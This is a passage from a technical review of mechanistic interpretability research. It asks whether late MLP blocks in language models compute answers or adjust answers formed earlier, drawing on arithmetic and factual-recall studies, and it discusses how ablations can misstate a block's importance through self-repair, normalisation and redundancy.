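The last token could still attend to itself in that experiment, so attention might have done some of the remaining work. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, ruled this out for sums of two numbers with three-digit results. Yan set the output of every attention block from layer 18 to layer 32 to zero, and Llama-3-8B kept at least 99.9% of its correct answers. When the zeroing started one layer earlier, the model lost nearly all of them. With no attention from layer 18 on, only MLP blocks can change the stream, so they must do whatever work is left. Yan also copied the last token's stream from one sum into another. From layer 17 on, the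 model always gave the answer to the first sum. This doesn't show how much work was left, since the copied stream may contain the finished answer or just both numbers.

Other recent work uses the late last-token MLP blocks as a starting point. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) looked for circuits that handle individual digits in Llama-3 and OLMo 2 models, and searched only the MLP layers after the numbers have reached the last token. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), which compared symbols, text and code, trained probes for the answer, then searched for neurons only at the last token from layer 16 on. Outside arithmetic, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patched MLP outputs at the last token across 160 pairs of prompts. Patching the blocks in layers 27, 28 and 31 moved the answer modestly towards the source prompt's answer,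 whichever prompt of the pair was the source.

The timing is tighter in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which examines how a Llama model works out, for example, which weekday comes a given number of days after another. Information about the number of days reaches the last token at layer 15, and the starting day probably arrives in layer 18. The resulting day is also present at that token from about layer 18. If the model combines the two inputs at the last token, it does so almost as soon as both have arrived, and later blocks already have the answer in their input.

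## The case that late MLP blocks adjust an answer formed earlier

On the rival view, the residual stream at the last token already represents 42, or something close to it, when it reaches the late MLP blocks. The blocks then raise the score of "42", lower the scores of competitors such as "52", or convert the answer into the form the prompt requires.

Most of the evidence comes from factual recall rather than arithmetic. To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model can retrieve information about the Space Needle at the tokens of its name, well before the last token of the prompt.

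### Causal tracing and its two sites

In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. It damages the subject of a sentence instead of swapping it for another subject. The researchers first ran GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, on a normal prompt and stored its activations. In a second run they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually made the model lose the answer. The third run had the same noise, but they put back one stored activation $h$, at one layer and one token, and let the rest of the network respond. If $P(o)$ is the probability of the correct answer in the normal run, $P^*(o)$ its probability with noise, and $P^*_h(o)$ its probability with noise and $h$ restored, then

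$$\text{TE} = P(o) - P^*(o), \qquad \text{IE}(h) = P^*_h(o) - P^*(o)$$

TE is the total damage, and IE is the part that restoring $h$ repairs. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the stream after layer 15 at the last token of the subject (the "le" of "Needle") recovered 8.7 points, almost half. Meng and colleagues call this the early site. The late site is the last token of the prompt in the last layers. They found the late site unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from the stream at that position.

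They then restored the outputs of MLP and attention blocks separately. At the early site, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. At the late site, attention mattered more. In arithmetic, by contrast, the MLP blocks at the last token had some of the largest effects.

In a further test, Meng and colleagues froze the subject token's MLP outputs at their noisy values. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring it in higher layers helped almost as much as before. Freezing attention outputs made no comparable difference. So the MLP blocks in between seem to add something that the answer depends on and that the stream doesn't yet contain in the lowest layers. Meng and colleagues proposed that these blocks recall facts about the subject and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last token, an account that gives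 the late MLP blocks no role.

However, causal tracing would miss some things a late MLP block could do. The noise obscures "the Space Needle" but leaves "is in downtown" intact. A late block that only signals that the answer should be a place would probably do so in the noisy run too, so restoring its output would change little. Restoring one activation at a time can also miss blocks that have an effect only together.

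### Recall in three steps

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how a fact gets from the subject to the last token. They used about 1,200 queries each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and kept only queries that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which it completed with "Apple".

They first blocked the last token's attention to certain earlier tokens, over several consecutive layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining tokens, which express the relation ("is owned by"), reduced it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. So the last token receives information about the relation before information about the subject.

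Next they decoded the stream at the subject's last token and measured what share of the top 50 tokens, leaving out common words, occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to almost half. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, for example, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP blocks to zero at this token cut the share by about 88% on average. Doing the same to attention blocks cut it by less than 30%.

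The last step selects one of these attributes. The researchers decoded each attention and MLP block's output at the last token and checked whether the top token was the model's final prediction. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention block passed this test in 68.2% of queries, and at least one MLP block in 31.3%. The two groups overlap, so their sum of nearly 100% is a coincidence. When an attention block extracted the answer, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own stream, so attention uses the relation to pick one attribute out of many rather than just copying the subject's top token.

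In this account, early MLP blocks store the facts and attention mostly selects among them. This fits Stolfo and colleagues' finding that the late last-token MLP blocks of GPT-J matter far less for factual questions than for arithmetic. But 31.3% of queries is not negligible, and in some of them no attention block gave the answer the highest score at any layer. The test is also strict, since a block can help "Apple" outscore its closest rival without giving it the highest score of about 50,000 tokens.

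### A late output that carries the operation

A model can need a late MLP block to produce a fact even if that block doesn't store the fact. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, one solved example and then the question "What is the capital of Poland?". They decoded the residual stream at the last token after every layer. The top token was "Poland" in layers 15 to 18. The MLP block in layer 19 changed it to "Warsaw", which remained the top token through the final layer.

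This block appears to write the answer. To check, Merullo and colleagues ran the model on a prompt unrelated to capitals, a repeating series such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which the model would normally continue with "China". When they replaced the outputs of the last five or six MLP blocks with the output vector from the original block, the top token became "Beijing". If the vector had mainly carried "Warsaw", it should have promoted "Warsaw" here too.

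Invented scores show how one vector can do both:

| Invented scores | "Poland" | "Warsaw" | "China" | "Beijing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream before the block, Poland prompt | 10 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Stream before the block, China prompt | 4 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Output of the block, both prompts | −1 | +3 | −1 | +3 |
| Sum, Poland prompt | 9 | 11 | 3 | 6 |
| Sum, China prompt | 3 | 6 | 9 | 11 |

The block raises the scores of capitals and lowers those of countries. In the Poland prompt, its direct effect on "Warsaw" relative to "Poland" is 4, so a researcher who compares these two tokens would conclude that the block writes the answer. Its direct effect on "Warsaw" relative to "Beijing" is 0. Swapping the block's outputs between the two prompts would change nothing, but removing the block would change the model's answer from "Warsaw" back to "Poland".

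In such a case the block carries no instance-specific information. It supplies the operation "name the capital", and the stream supplies the country. Whether the block computes the answer then depends on what counts as computing, because "Warsaw" becomes the top token only after the block but already ranked above every other capital in the incoming stream.

Across the countries tested, the inserted vector improved the average rank of the correct capital from about 10th to 3rd, but put it first in only 21.3% of cases. A vector for capitalising words put the right token first in 53.5% of cases, and one for forming the past tense did so in 7.8%. In about 37% of the country prompts, the vector had no real effect. It may have failed because the block's normal output also contains something specific to the country, which a vector taken from a single prompt lacks, or because the repeated series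 pushes the model strongly towards "China". Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had learned only weak links between some countries and their capitals.

Their capitalisation experiments are clearer. The task is to name the colour of an object from a list in the prompt, and the solved example shows whether to write it as "Silver" or "silver". For lower case, the model can copy the word from the prompt. Removing the last 24 MLP blocks from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, reduced accuracy by 17% when the model only had to copy the colour and by 73% when it had to capitalise it. The late blocks therefore mattered much more for capitalising the colour than for finding it.

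GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on the capitalised version fell from 41% to 4.5% when the top third of its MLP blocks was removed. Replacing each missing block's output with the same capitalisation vector raised it to 29.5%. This vector was identical for every prompt, so it carried no information about which colour to name. Most of what these blocks contributed to accuracy therefore did not depend on the particular prompt.

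Merullo and colleagues found this mechanism for relations that pair each item with exactly one other, such as countries and capitals, but not for relations like country and official language, where several countries share an answer. In GPT-J the capitalisation vector worked well, but the vectors for capital cities and past tenses had much weaker effects. Even in GPT-2 Medium no single block was enough, but inserting the vector at any one layer from 18 on gave the right token a similar small boost. This suggests that several late blocks push in the same direction.

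### Choosing a letter and then raising its score

Multiple-choice questions separate the moment when a model selects an answer from the moment when that answer gets a high score. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied questions with four options, which the model has to answer with the correct letter. They moved the correct option from A to B without changing the question. They then copied the residual stream at the last token from the B version into a run on the A version, one layer at a time.

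In Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the stream at layers before 24 did not change the predicted letter. Copying it at layer 24 did, and the later layers did not undo the change. So the information that determines the letter reaches the last token by layer 24, but the logit lens shows the largest increases in the letter's score at layers 26 and 29. Layer 24 was also the key layer on HellaSwag, a harder benchmark about how everyday situations continue, where layers 22 and 23 had small effects.

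The rival view predicts this order, with selection first and a rise in score afterwards. The result is less informative about MLP blocks, because Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute the selection mainly to attention and the later rise to a small number of attention heads. They also call layer 24 a middle layer, but it is three quarters of the way through the network and therefore late by the definition used here. The letters are also in the prompt, so the model never has to produce anything new, much like when it copies a colour in lower case.

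Late layers sometimes changed which token scored highest. When the options had unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and a small Qwen model sometimes gave high scores to A, B, C and D at first, and switched to the labels in the prompt only in later layers. In these cases, earlier layers may already have determined the option, but ablating the late layers could still change the printed answer from right to wrong.

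Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) proposed a similar general sequence of four stages in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They based this hypothesis partly on experiments in which they deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy. The first stage combines tokens into larger units, and the second builds features of the entities and the task. In the third, from about the middle of the network, the residual stream shifts towards specific output tokens, and in the fourth the last layers sharpen the prediction. They link the last two stages to two kinds of MLP neurons. Prediction neurons have value vectors that raise the scores of a set of related tokens, while suppression neurons have value vectors that lower them. Suppression neurons become more prominent towards the end of the network.

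Suppression neurons fit the idea of adjustment well, but prediction neurons fit either view. The neurons in Llama3-8B that raise the scores of a range of results could count as prediction neurons, and they appear to be part of the calculation.

### The last MLP block of GPT-2 Small

A preprint by a single author makes the most detailed case for adjustment, for one block of one small model. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, sorted the 3,072 neurons in the last MLP block of GPT-2 Small (block 11, counting from 0) by when they are active on 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Twenty-seven of them received names and roles:

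- 7 "consensus" neurons, which are active on most tokens and respond to different signs of ordinary, predictable text;
- 5 neurons that push towards very common tokens such as "the" and "and";
- 10 neurons that mostly lower the scores of wrong candidates;
- 5 neurons that respond to boundaries between clauses or paragraphs.

Balogh describes these neurons as a routing program for exceptions. One of them, neuron 2123, is strongly active on 11.3% of tokens. These are often word fragments, where the text so far leaves the continuation unclear. But setting this neuron to zero changed the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by less than 0.1%. The neuron indicates which pattern of activity is present but doesn't control it, so Balogh calls the program diagnostic, not causal. Setting all 20 neurons outside the consensus group to zero raised perplexity by 2.1%.

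The effect of the whole block varied with the number of active consensus neurons. On average, the block raised the probability of the actual next token by 18.7 percentage points when none was active and lowered it by 2.0 points when all seven were. The average effect was negative whenever at least five were active, as they were for 89% of the tokens tested. This is expected if the block mainly corrects poor predictions. Even with all seven active, though, the block moved the actual next token into first place more often (7,674 times) than out of it (3,530 times).

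Balogh also looked for facts in the roughly 3,040 remaining neurons. For each of 160 factual prompts, Balogh added up these neurons' contributions, leaving out the rest of the model, and ranked all tokens by the result. The correct token reached the top ten in 18 prompts, or 11%. "Second" came first after a phrase about 300,000 km, but "Paris" ranked 6,092nd in a prompt about France. So these neurons rarely make the answer stand out by themselves. They could still help to decide between close candidates. In the invented example about Poland, the block's output gives "Warsaw" no higher score than any other capital, but the model needs that output to answer correctly.

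Dai and colleagues introduced the term "knowledge neurons" for neurons that appear to store a particular fact. Balogh applied their method, which ranks neurons by how strongly they influence the answer's score, to block 11 on 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for each prompt were among the 27 named neurons, several of which appeared for nearly every prompt. Surprisingly, setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 of the 20 prompts and fell clearly for one.

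A neuron that stores "Paris" should not be on the list for most other facts, and removing it should not make "Paris" more likely. According to Balogh, these neurons make words like "the" more likely, so removing them leaves the factual answer with less competition. That seems plausible, but the test used only 20 prompts. It also covered only the last block, so it doesn't show that MLP blocks in general lack facts. The early site in GPT-2 XL was in the middle layers and at a different token.

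Decoding the stream step by step gives examples of both roles. In "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", "moon" is already the top prediction before the last block. The neurons for common words then shift the prediction towards "the", and the remaining neurons shift it back to "moon". But in the prompt about the speed of light, "second" becomes the top prediction only in the last layer.

### Moving an answer between two phrasings

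A model may answer a question correctly in one format and wrongly in another. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) used such pairs to find where the successful run has something that the failed run lacks. The two prompts ask for the same fact and differ only in layout and instructions, for example "Question:" and "Answer:" in place of "Q:" and "A:". This avoids a problem with most patching experiments, in which the two prompts have different answers.

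They tested eight Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and later five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion. At the last token, they copied activations from the successful run into the failed one and checked whether the first token of the correct answer now ranked highest among tokens with letters or digits. As a control, they copied activations from a successful run on a different question. "Late" here means the last quarter of the layers.

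| Model (number of pairs) | Stream entering the late layers | Late MLP outputs | Late attention outputs | Middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (45) | 88.9% / 2.2% | 64.4% / 8.9% | 24.4% / 22.2% | 62.2% |
| Mistral-7B (34) | 67.6% / 0% | 61.8% / 5.9% | 35.3% / 32.4% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (20) | 80.0% / 0% | 90.0% / 0% | 45.0% / 0% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-14B (60) | 66.7% / 0% | 58.3% / 0% | 56.7% / 15.0% | 51.7% |

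The first number in each cell is the recovery rate with activations from the same fact, and the second is the rate with activations from a different fact. The paper gives no different-fact rate for the middle layers.

The stream results favour the view that late MLP blocks adjust an answer formed earlier. In most pairs, the stream already contains what the model needs for the right answer before the last quarter of the network begins. But as with any transfer of the whole stream, this information may not be the finished answer.

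The late MLP outputs also carry something specific to the fact. Copying them alone recovered the answer in 50% to 90% of pairs in the original eight models, and the same outputs from a different fact did so in at most 9.7%. The difference was statistically significant in all 13 models. For late attention it was significant in only four of the 13. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, late attention outputs from an unrelated question helped almost as much as those from the same question, so they may mostly convey how to respond to the format. (The unrelated question could also involve a different kind of relation, such as authorship instead of birthplace. Part of the gap in the other columns may therefore come from the type of answer, not the individual fact.)

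Transfers from the middle layers recovered 39% to 77% of pairs across the 13 models. Every later component could respond to these transfers, so the late MLP blocks may have passed on or amplified what the middle layers supplied. Ruscio and Thompson do not establish where the support for the answer arises or whether MLP blocks amplify it.

An earlier version of the paper located the effect in the late layers. It computed the component transfers by adding up contributions instead of running the network. It also rescaled the final stream twice, which distorted many of its measurements. The corrected version withdraws the claim about late layers and reports the results above.

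In the same models, an answer can also be present in the residual stream without becoming the output. In 23% to 42% of the questions that a model failed, the logit lens ranked the correct first token above up to eight alternatives of the same type in at least one middle or later layer. A trained probe found the correct token in 25% to 31% of cases, compared with 10% to 15% for a probe trained on random labels.

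Ruscio and Thompson then edited the final stream of failed runs so that it supported the correct token as strongly as in a typical successful run. This put the token first in 83% to 92% of failures in the original eight models, and in 47% to 85% in the Qwen3 models. The edit specifies which token to favour, and a wrong token would probably often rank first with the same support, so these results don't prove that only a small adjustment was missing. The edit also worked less often on failures where the logit lens had found the answer than on comparable failures where it had not. The gap was 7 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model, though it was not statistically clear in every model.

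### When an adjustment carries the answer

Many of these findings are compatible with the view that late MLP blocks compute and hold the answer. A block that raises the score of "Seattle" after the Space Needle and of "Paris" after the Eiffel Tower has to produce different outputs for the two landmarks. A neuron that responds to the residual stream's representation of Seattle only strengthens an existing answer, but its output still contains that answer. Moving the output to another prompt would therefore promote "Seattle" there too. The late MLP transfers between phrasings are consistent with this.

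So late blocks that adjust an answer may also carry it, but they do not compute it. The vector for capitals is different, because the same vector promotes "Warsaw" in one prompt and "Beijing" in another. Whether a late block that adjusts an answer carries instance-specific information therefore depends on the kind of adjustment it makes.

It is also hard to say when an answer has been formed. If "Seattle" ranks second behind "Portland" in the stream, a small adjustment can make it the output, but if it ranks 1,000th, most of the selection still has to happen, even though the logit lens could in principle find a trace of it much earlier. On the failed questions where the correct token is readable, the model still outputs another one, so a trace is not enough for the model to give that answer.

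The evidence about facts may not apply to sums. A model can prepare a list of facts about Iron Man before it knows the question, and attention can then select one, but the model cannot prepare a list of all sums that begin with 17. In the arithmetic experiments on Llama-3-8B, the two numbers appear to reach the last token separately, and MLP blocks have to do whatever computation remains.

Even block 11 of GPT-2 Small behaves differently in the greater-than task, which uses sentences about wars. Its output there depended on the start year in the prompt. Block 10 turned a signal for the start year into one for later years. This step adjusts an earlier signal, but it is also the step that produces a valid answer.

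## Why an ablation can misstate a block's importance

Both cases rely partly on experiments that remove a block's output and measure how much worse the answer gets. The effect depends on what the block contributed, but also on what replaces its output, how later components respond, whether another block can do the same job, and which token positions the experiment covers.

### The replacement value

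In an invented example, a block's output has one coordinate that always lies between 9 and 11 on additions, and a later neuron responds to how far this coordinate is from 10. Mean ablation sets the coordinate to about 10, which removes the information about the particular sum but keeps the coordinate in its usual range. Zero ablation sets it to 0, ten times as far from 10 as any addition puts it. The later neuron then gets an input it never received in training, and its output may disrupt the answer for reasons unrelated to the sum. All of this damage would count toward the block's measured importance.

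Mean and resample ablation reduce this problem but don't remove it. Rushing and Nanda point out in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) that an ablation can create a combination of activations that no input would produce. Resample ablation can also add information. If the replacement comes from a run on "17 + 35 =", the block's output may now support "52", which lowers the probability of the answer "42" more than an uninformative value would. Another option is optimal ablation (Li and Janson, 2024), which chooses the replacement value by optimisation.

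For some measurements, the choice of replacement value seems to make little difference. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) removed the components with the largest direct effects from a small model and counted how often its prediction changed. The results for zeros, averages and resampled values agreed to within seven percentage points. Oskin's explanation is that a large contribution disappears whichever value replaces it.

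The model had the same design as GPT-2 Small, and each component was a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head. Replacing a whole MLP block of 3,072 neurons changes the residual stream much more, so the three conventions may disagree more for blocks. Counting changed predictions also misses any difference in damage too small to change the top token.

Oskin found that the choice of replacement value matters far more in tests of sufficiency, which replace almost everything at a position, than in tests that replace only a few components. Eight of the model's 46,080 components were typically enough to reproduce a prediction when all others at the position were set to zero. In a related search, though, the typical set had 16 components with zeros and a similar 18 when Oskin instead used a linear estimate of what the layers normally pass on.

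### Compensation by later components

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated the attention and MLP blocks of a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, one at a time, on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced each block's output at the last token with outputs from 15 other prompts, then compared the ablation's total effect on the model's top token with the block's direct effect.

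For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a block was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because removing a block takes away its direct contribution and may also disrupt later blocks that depend on it.

To find out why, they remeasured the direct effects of all later blocks after each ablation. When they removed the attention block in layer 18, for example, the attention block in layer 20 contributed much more to the top token's score. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP blocks, which often lower the top token's score in the intact model, also compensated by lowering it less when an attention block that promotes this token was missing.

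The model compensated for the ablation even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout causes models to compensate.

McGrath and colleagues describe the two effects with toy circuits in which one component adds an amount to the output and a second one reacts to it. If the amount is 2, the circuits behave as follows:

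| Toy circuit | Second component, intact | Output, intact | Second component after removing the first | Output after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Removing the first component does not change the output of either circuit. For erasure this result is accurate, because the component's contribution never affected the output. But the ablation also makes the first component of the backup circuit look unimportant, even though it supplies the whole output of the intact model.

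In Chinchilla, the compensation was partial. When the researchers removed attention blocks in the middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. MLP blocks accounted for more of the response in deeper layers, and at layer 23 almost all of it came from MLP blocks that lowered the top token's score less than before. A linear fit to the removed block's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the response at that layer.

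The last few blocks have little after them to compensate for their removal, so ablations may make them look more important than earlier ones. Suppose a middle block has a direct effect of 3 and the last MLP block has one of 1.5. If later components restore 70% of the middle block's lost effect and none of the last block's, the ablation effects are 0.9 and 1.5. The last block then ranks higher, although its direct effect is half as large. This doesn't always happen, because a middle block can also have effects through later components, and losing these adds to the damage when it is removed.

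If a late MLP block lowers the top token's score, removing the block would increase that score. A researcher who looks only for a drop in the score would then conclude that the model doesn't need the block.

### Erasure by a few neurons

Rushing and Nanda studied ordinary text instead of factual prompts, and removed single attention heads instead of whole blocks. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

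where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

In their example of erasure, one component adds an amount $x$ to a score and a later component responds by subtracting $0.7x$. If the first component is a block that adds 2, the later one subtracts 1.4, so together they contribute 0.6. Removing the block also removes the response to it, so the score falls by 0.6 instead of 2. The difference of 1.4 is the self-repair.

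This happens only if the later component responds to the first one. If both respond to a third component upstream, removing the first leaves the −1.4 in place and lowers the total by the full 2. The direct effects are +2 and −1.4 in both cases, so they don't determine how much an ablation will lower the total.

Within MLP blocks, a few neurons account for much of this erasure. Rushing and Nanda removed a head just before the last MLP block of Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where that block repaired most. The neuron with the largest repair usually lowered the correct token's score in the intact model, and lowered it less after the head was removed. Yet the block as a whole nearly always raised that score. So a late MLP block can raise an answer's score while cancelling part of another component's contribution to it, and the block's overall direct effect is only the net of the two.

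In Llama-7B, whose MLP blocks have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of a removed head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. Different neurons compensated on different texts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly, but their changes largely cancelled out.

The amount of repair varied widely from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes the correct token's score rose above its original level. Rushing and Nanda still think ablations can identify most of the important components, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and repair is seldom complete. Ablations are more likely to misclassify borderline components.

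### The effect of normalisation

Some repair happens without any component reacting. The final rescaling divides the stream by a number $S$ that grows with the stream's overall size. Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$, and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a component with no attention or MLP block after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

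$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, the removed component's direct effect was 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is $0.02 \times 15 = 0.30$ and the second is $1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.51$, so the score falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss. The same formula applies to the last MLP block, so this kind of repair can occur there too, even though no later components can compensate for the block's removal.

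The replacement value also affects the normalisation divisor. Ablating one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, shrank the divisor on every token with zero ablation, on 98.75% with mean ablation and on 90.66% with resample ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the same model could raise the correct token's score even where the head had supported that token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they had to cap extreme values to get this number and treat it only as a rough indication.

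Comparing the scores of two tokens reduces the distortion. If "42" has a score of 15 and "52" a score of 12, multiplying both by 1.02 adds 0.30 to the score of "42" but only 0.06 to the difference between them. Oskin recommends measuring damage by this difference, with the strongest competitor as the second token. In Oskin's small model, an ablation rarely appeared helpful by one measure and harmful by the other. In some models trained by others, this happened in up to 45% of cases.

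### Counterweights in the intact model

A component that always opposes another would produce the same measurements as one that reacts to damage by repairing it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of what looks like self-repair comes from components of the first kind, which they call counterweights. A counterweight pushes against a signal in the intact model, and removing the signal ends the push.

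An ordinary ablation compares only two states, with the signal and without it, so it can't show whether a component switches on when the signal is missing or always responds in proportion to its input. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal in steps.

Researchers asked four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons in the second half of the layers accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer. They call these neurons the core.

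Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on one statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner statement. With the midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and the difference $\Delta = a' - a$, setting the neuron to a value $v$ gives the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged. A dose of 0 makes it the same for both statements, and a dose of −1 replaces it with the value from the partner statement. Every ablation of the neuron corresponds to some dose, but that dose differs between pairs. The table shows this for two invented pairs in a dataset where the neuron's average activation is 2.1.

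| Replacement value | Dose if $a = 3$ and $a' = 1$ | Dose if $a = 2.6$ and $a' = 2.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the pair | 0 | 0 |
| Average, 2.1 | 0.1 | −4 |
| Zero | −2 | −25 |

For the first pair, mean ablation does roughly what a researcher wants. For the second, it pushes the neuron well past its value on the partner statement, which adds a strong signal for the opposite answer. In the real data, mean ablation produced doses as far from zero as 5.1. Resample ablation from an even mix of true and false statements tends to give doses near 1 or −1, so it either changes the signal little or reverses it.

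Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later neuron or direction contributed to the correct answer at different doses. To do this, they swapped its activation for the one from the partner statement, with the core still altered, and recorded how much support the correct answer lost. Between doses of −1 and 1, they propose that the contribution $E$ follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

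The constant "own" is what the neuron contributes independently of the core, and $\gamma$ is its response to the core. When $\gamma$ is negative, this response opposes the core's signal. For example, with own = 0.2 and $\gamma$ = −0.7, the neuron contributes −0.5 in the intact model, 0.2 when the core carries no signal, and 0.9 when the signal is reversed. The same fixed rule produces all three values, although the increase can look like a compensation mechanism that switches on after the damage.

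Of 81 neurons and other directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In Gemma, the contribution of one neuron in layer 38 went from −2.1 in the intact model to 3.9 as the dose fell. The researchers fitted the lines to three doses and tested them at 0.5 and −0.5, where the predictions were typically off by 9% of each neuron's response range. If a component switched on only when the signal was lost, its response would have stayed flat at first and then jumped. But because the test doses lie between the fitted ones, a slightly curved response could also have passed this test.

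They also found that later components tended to respond more strongly when their input weights lined up more closely with the core's output, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The weights didn't predict whether a component would oppose or support the core. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. But the two measures differ, and replacing an activation with the one from a partner statement doesn't necessarily shrink the stream much.

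The researchers picked directions that strongly promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity, which partly explains why 52 of the 68 were counterweights. That proportion can't be generalised to a whole MLP block.

### The test on name prediction

The same researchers also tested their account on a task where others had already described backup behaviour. GPT-2 Small has to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues had identified "name mover" heads that copy this name to the output, "backup" heads that contribute more when the name movers are missing, and "negative name mover" heads that lower the name's score.

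Rushing and Nanda offer one explanation for the backup heads. The residual stream may contain a signal that a name is needed, and the first head able to supply the name may also add a signal that this has been done. If that head is removed, the second signal is missing, so a later head supplies the name. In support of this, the backup heads began to move names when they received the stream that normally goes to the name movers. But other kinds of head don't seem to have such backups.

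Ahmad and colleagues used two name movers in layer 9 as the core and varied their dose. Seven of the ten later heads that this could affect followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights. One of the other three had a clearly curved response that fell and then rose. This head gets most of its information about the name movers through another head in layer 10. When they held that layer 10 head fixed along with the core, the response became nearly straight, and the share of variance explained by a line rose from 41% to 97%.

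Ten heads in one small model are a limited test. Without the measurements from the intact model, two of the later heads no longer passed, and a head that the core can't influence did. The test also covered only attention heads, so for MLP blocks the evidence for this account comes from the true-or-false task.

If the counterweight account is right, ablation may measure a block's contribution more accurately than the direct effect does. In the example, the first block has a direct effect of 2, but a later block subtracts 1.4 as part of how the intact model works, so the first block's net contribution is 0.6. With a true backup, which contributes only after the ablation, the direct effect is closer to what the ablated block does in the intact model.

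### When either of two blocks is enough

An ablation can also miss a block's importance when no other component reacts to the removal. Suppose the correct answer is "42", and the model gives whichever answer has the highest score. "52" has a score of 10, while "42" has a score of 15, including 3 from each of two late blocks. Removing one of these blocks lowers the score of "42" to 12, so the model still answers correctly. Removing both lowers it to 9, and the model answers "52". If a researcher removes one block at a time and counts wrong answers, neither block appears to matter.

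In this example, measuring the score of "42" instead of the model's answer would reveal both blocks' contributions, because ablating either one lowers the score by 3. Measuring the score can still miss a block's contribution if the second block adds more when the first is ablated.

Oskin's search for small sufficient sets provides evidence that this kind of redundancy is common. Oskin ran the search twice for each prediction, once starting from the components whose removal changes the prediction and once from a random set. The two resulting sets had at least half of their members in common for about half of the predictions, but none in common for a fifth. For that fifth, the model must have had at least two separate ways to produce the prediction, although each set was sufficient only with everything else at the position set to zero, and the two sets may not work independently in the intact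 model.

Removing several blocks together can reveal redundancy, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 32 MLP blocks has 496 pairs and 4,960 triples. Larger ablations also take the model further from its normal states, and the remaining components still compensate for those removed. When Oskin removed between 4 and 64 components at once, the score of the predicted token fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of the components' direct effects.

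Two important components can mask part of each other's effect. In the true-or-false experiments, some models had two core neurons. At small changes in dose, altering both shifted the later neurons by more than the sum of the shifts from altering each alone, because when only one was altered, the other still carried part of the signal.

### Why patching and weight ablation measure different things

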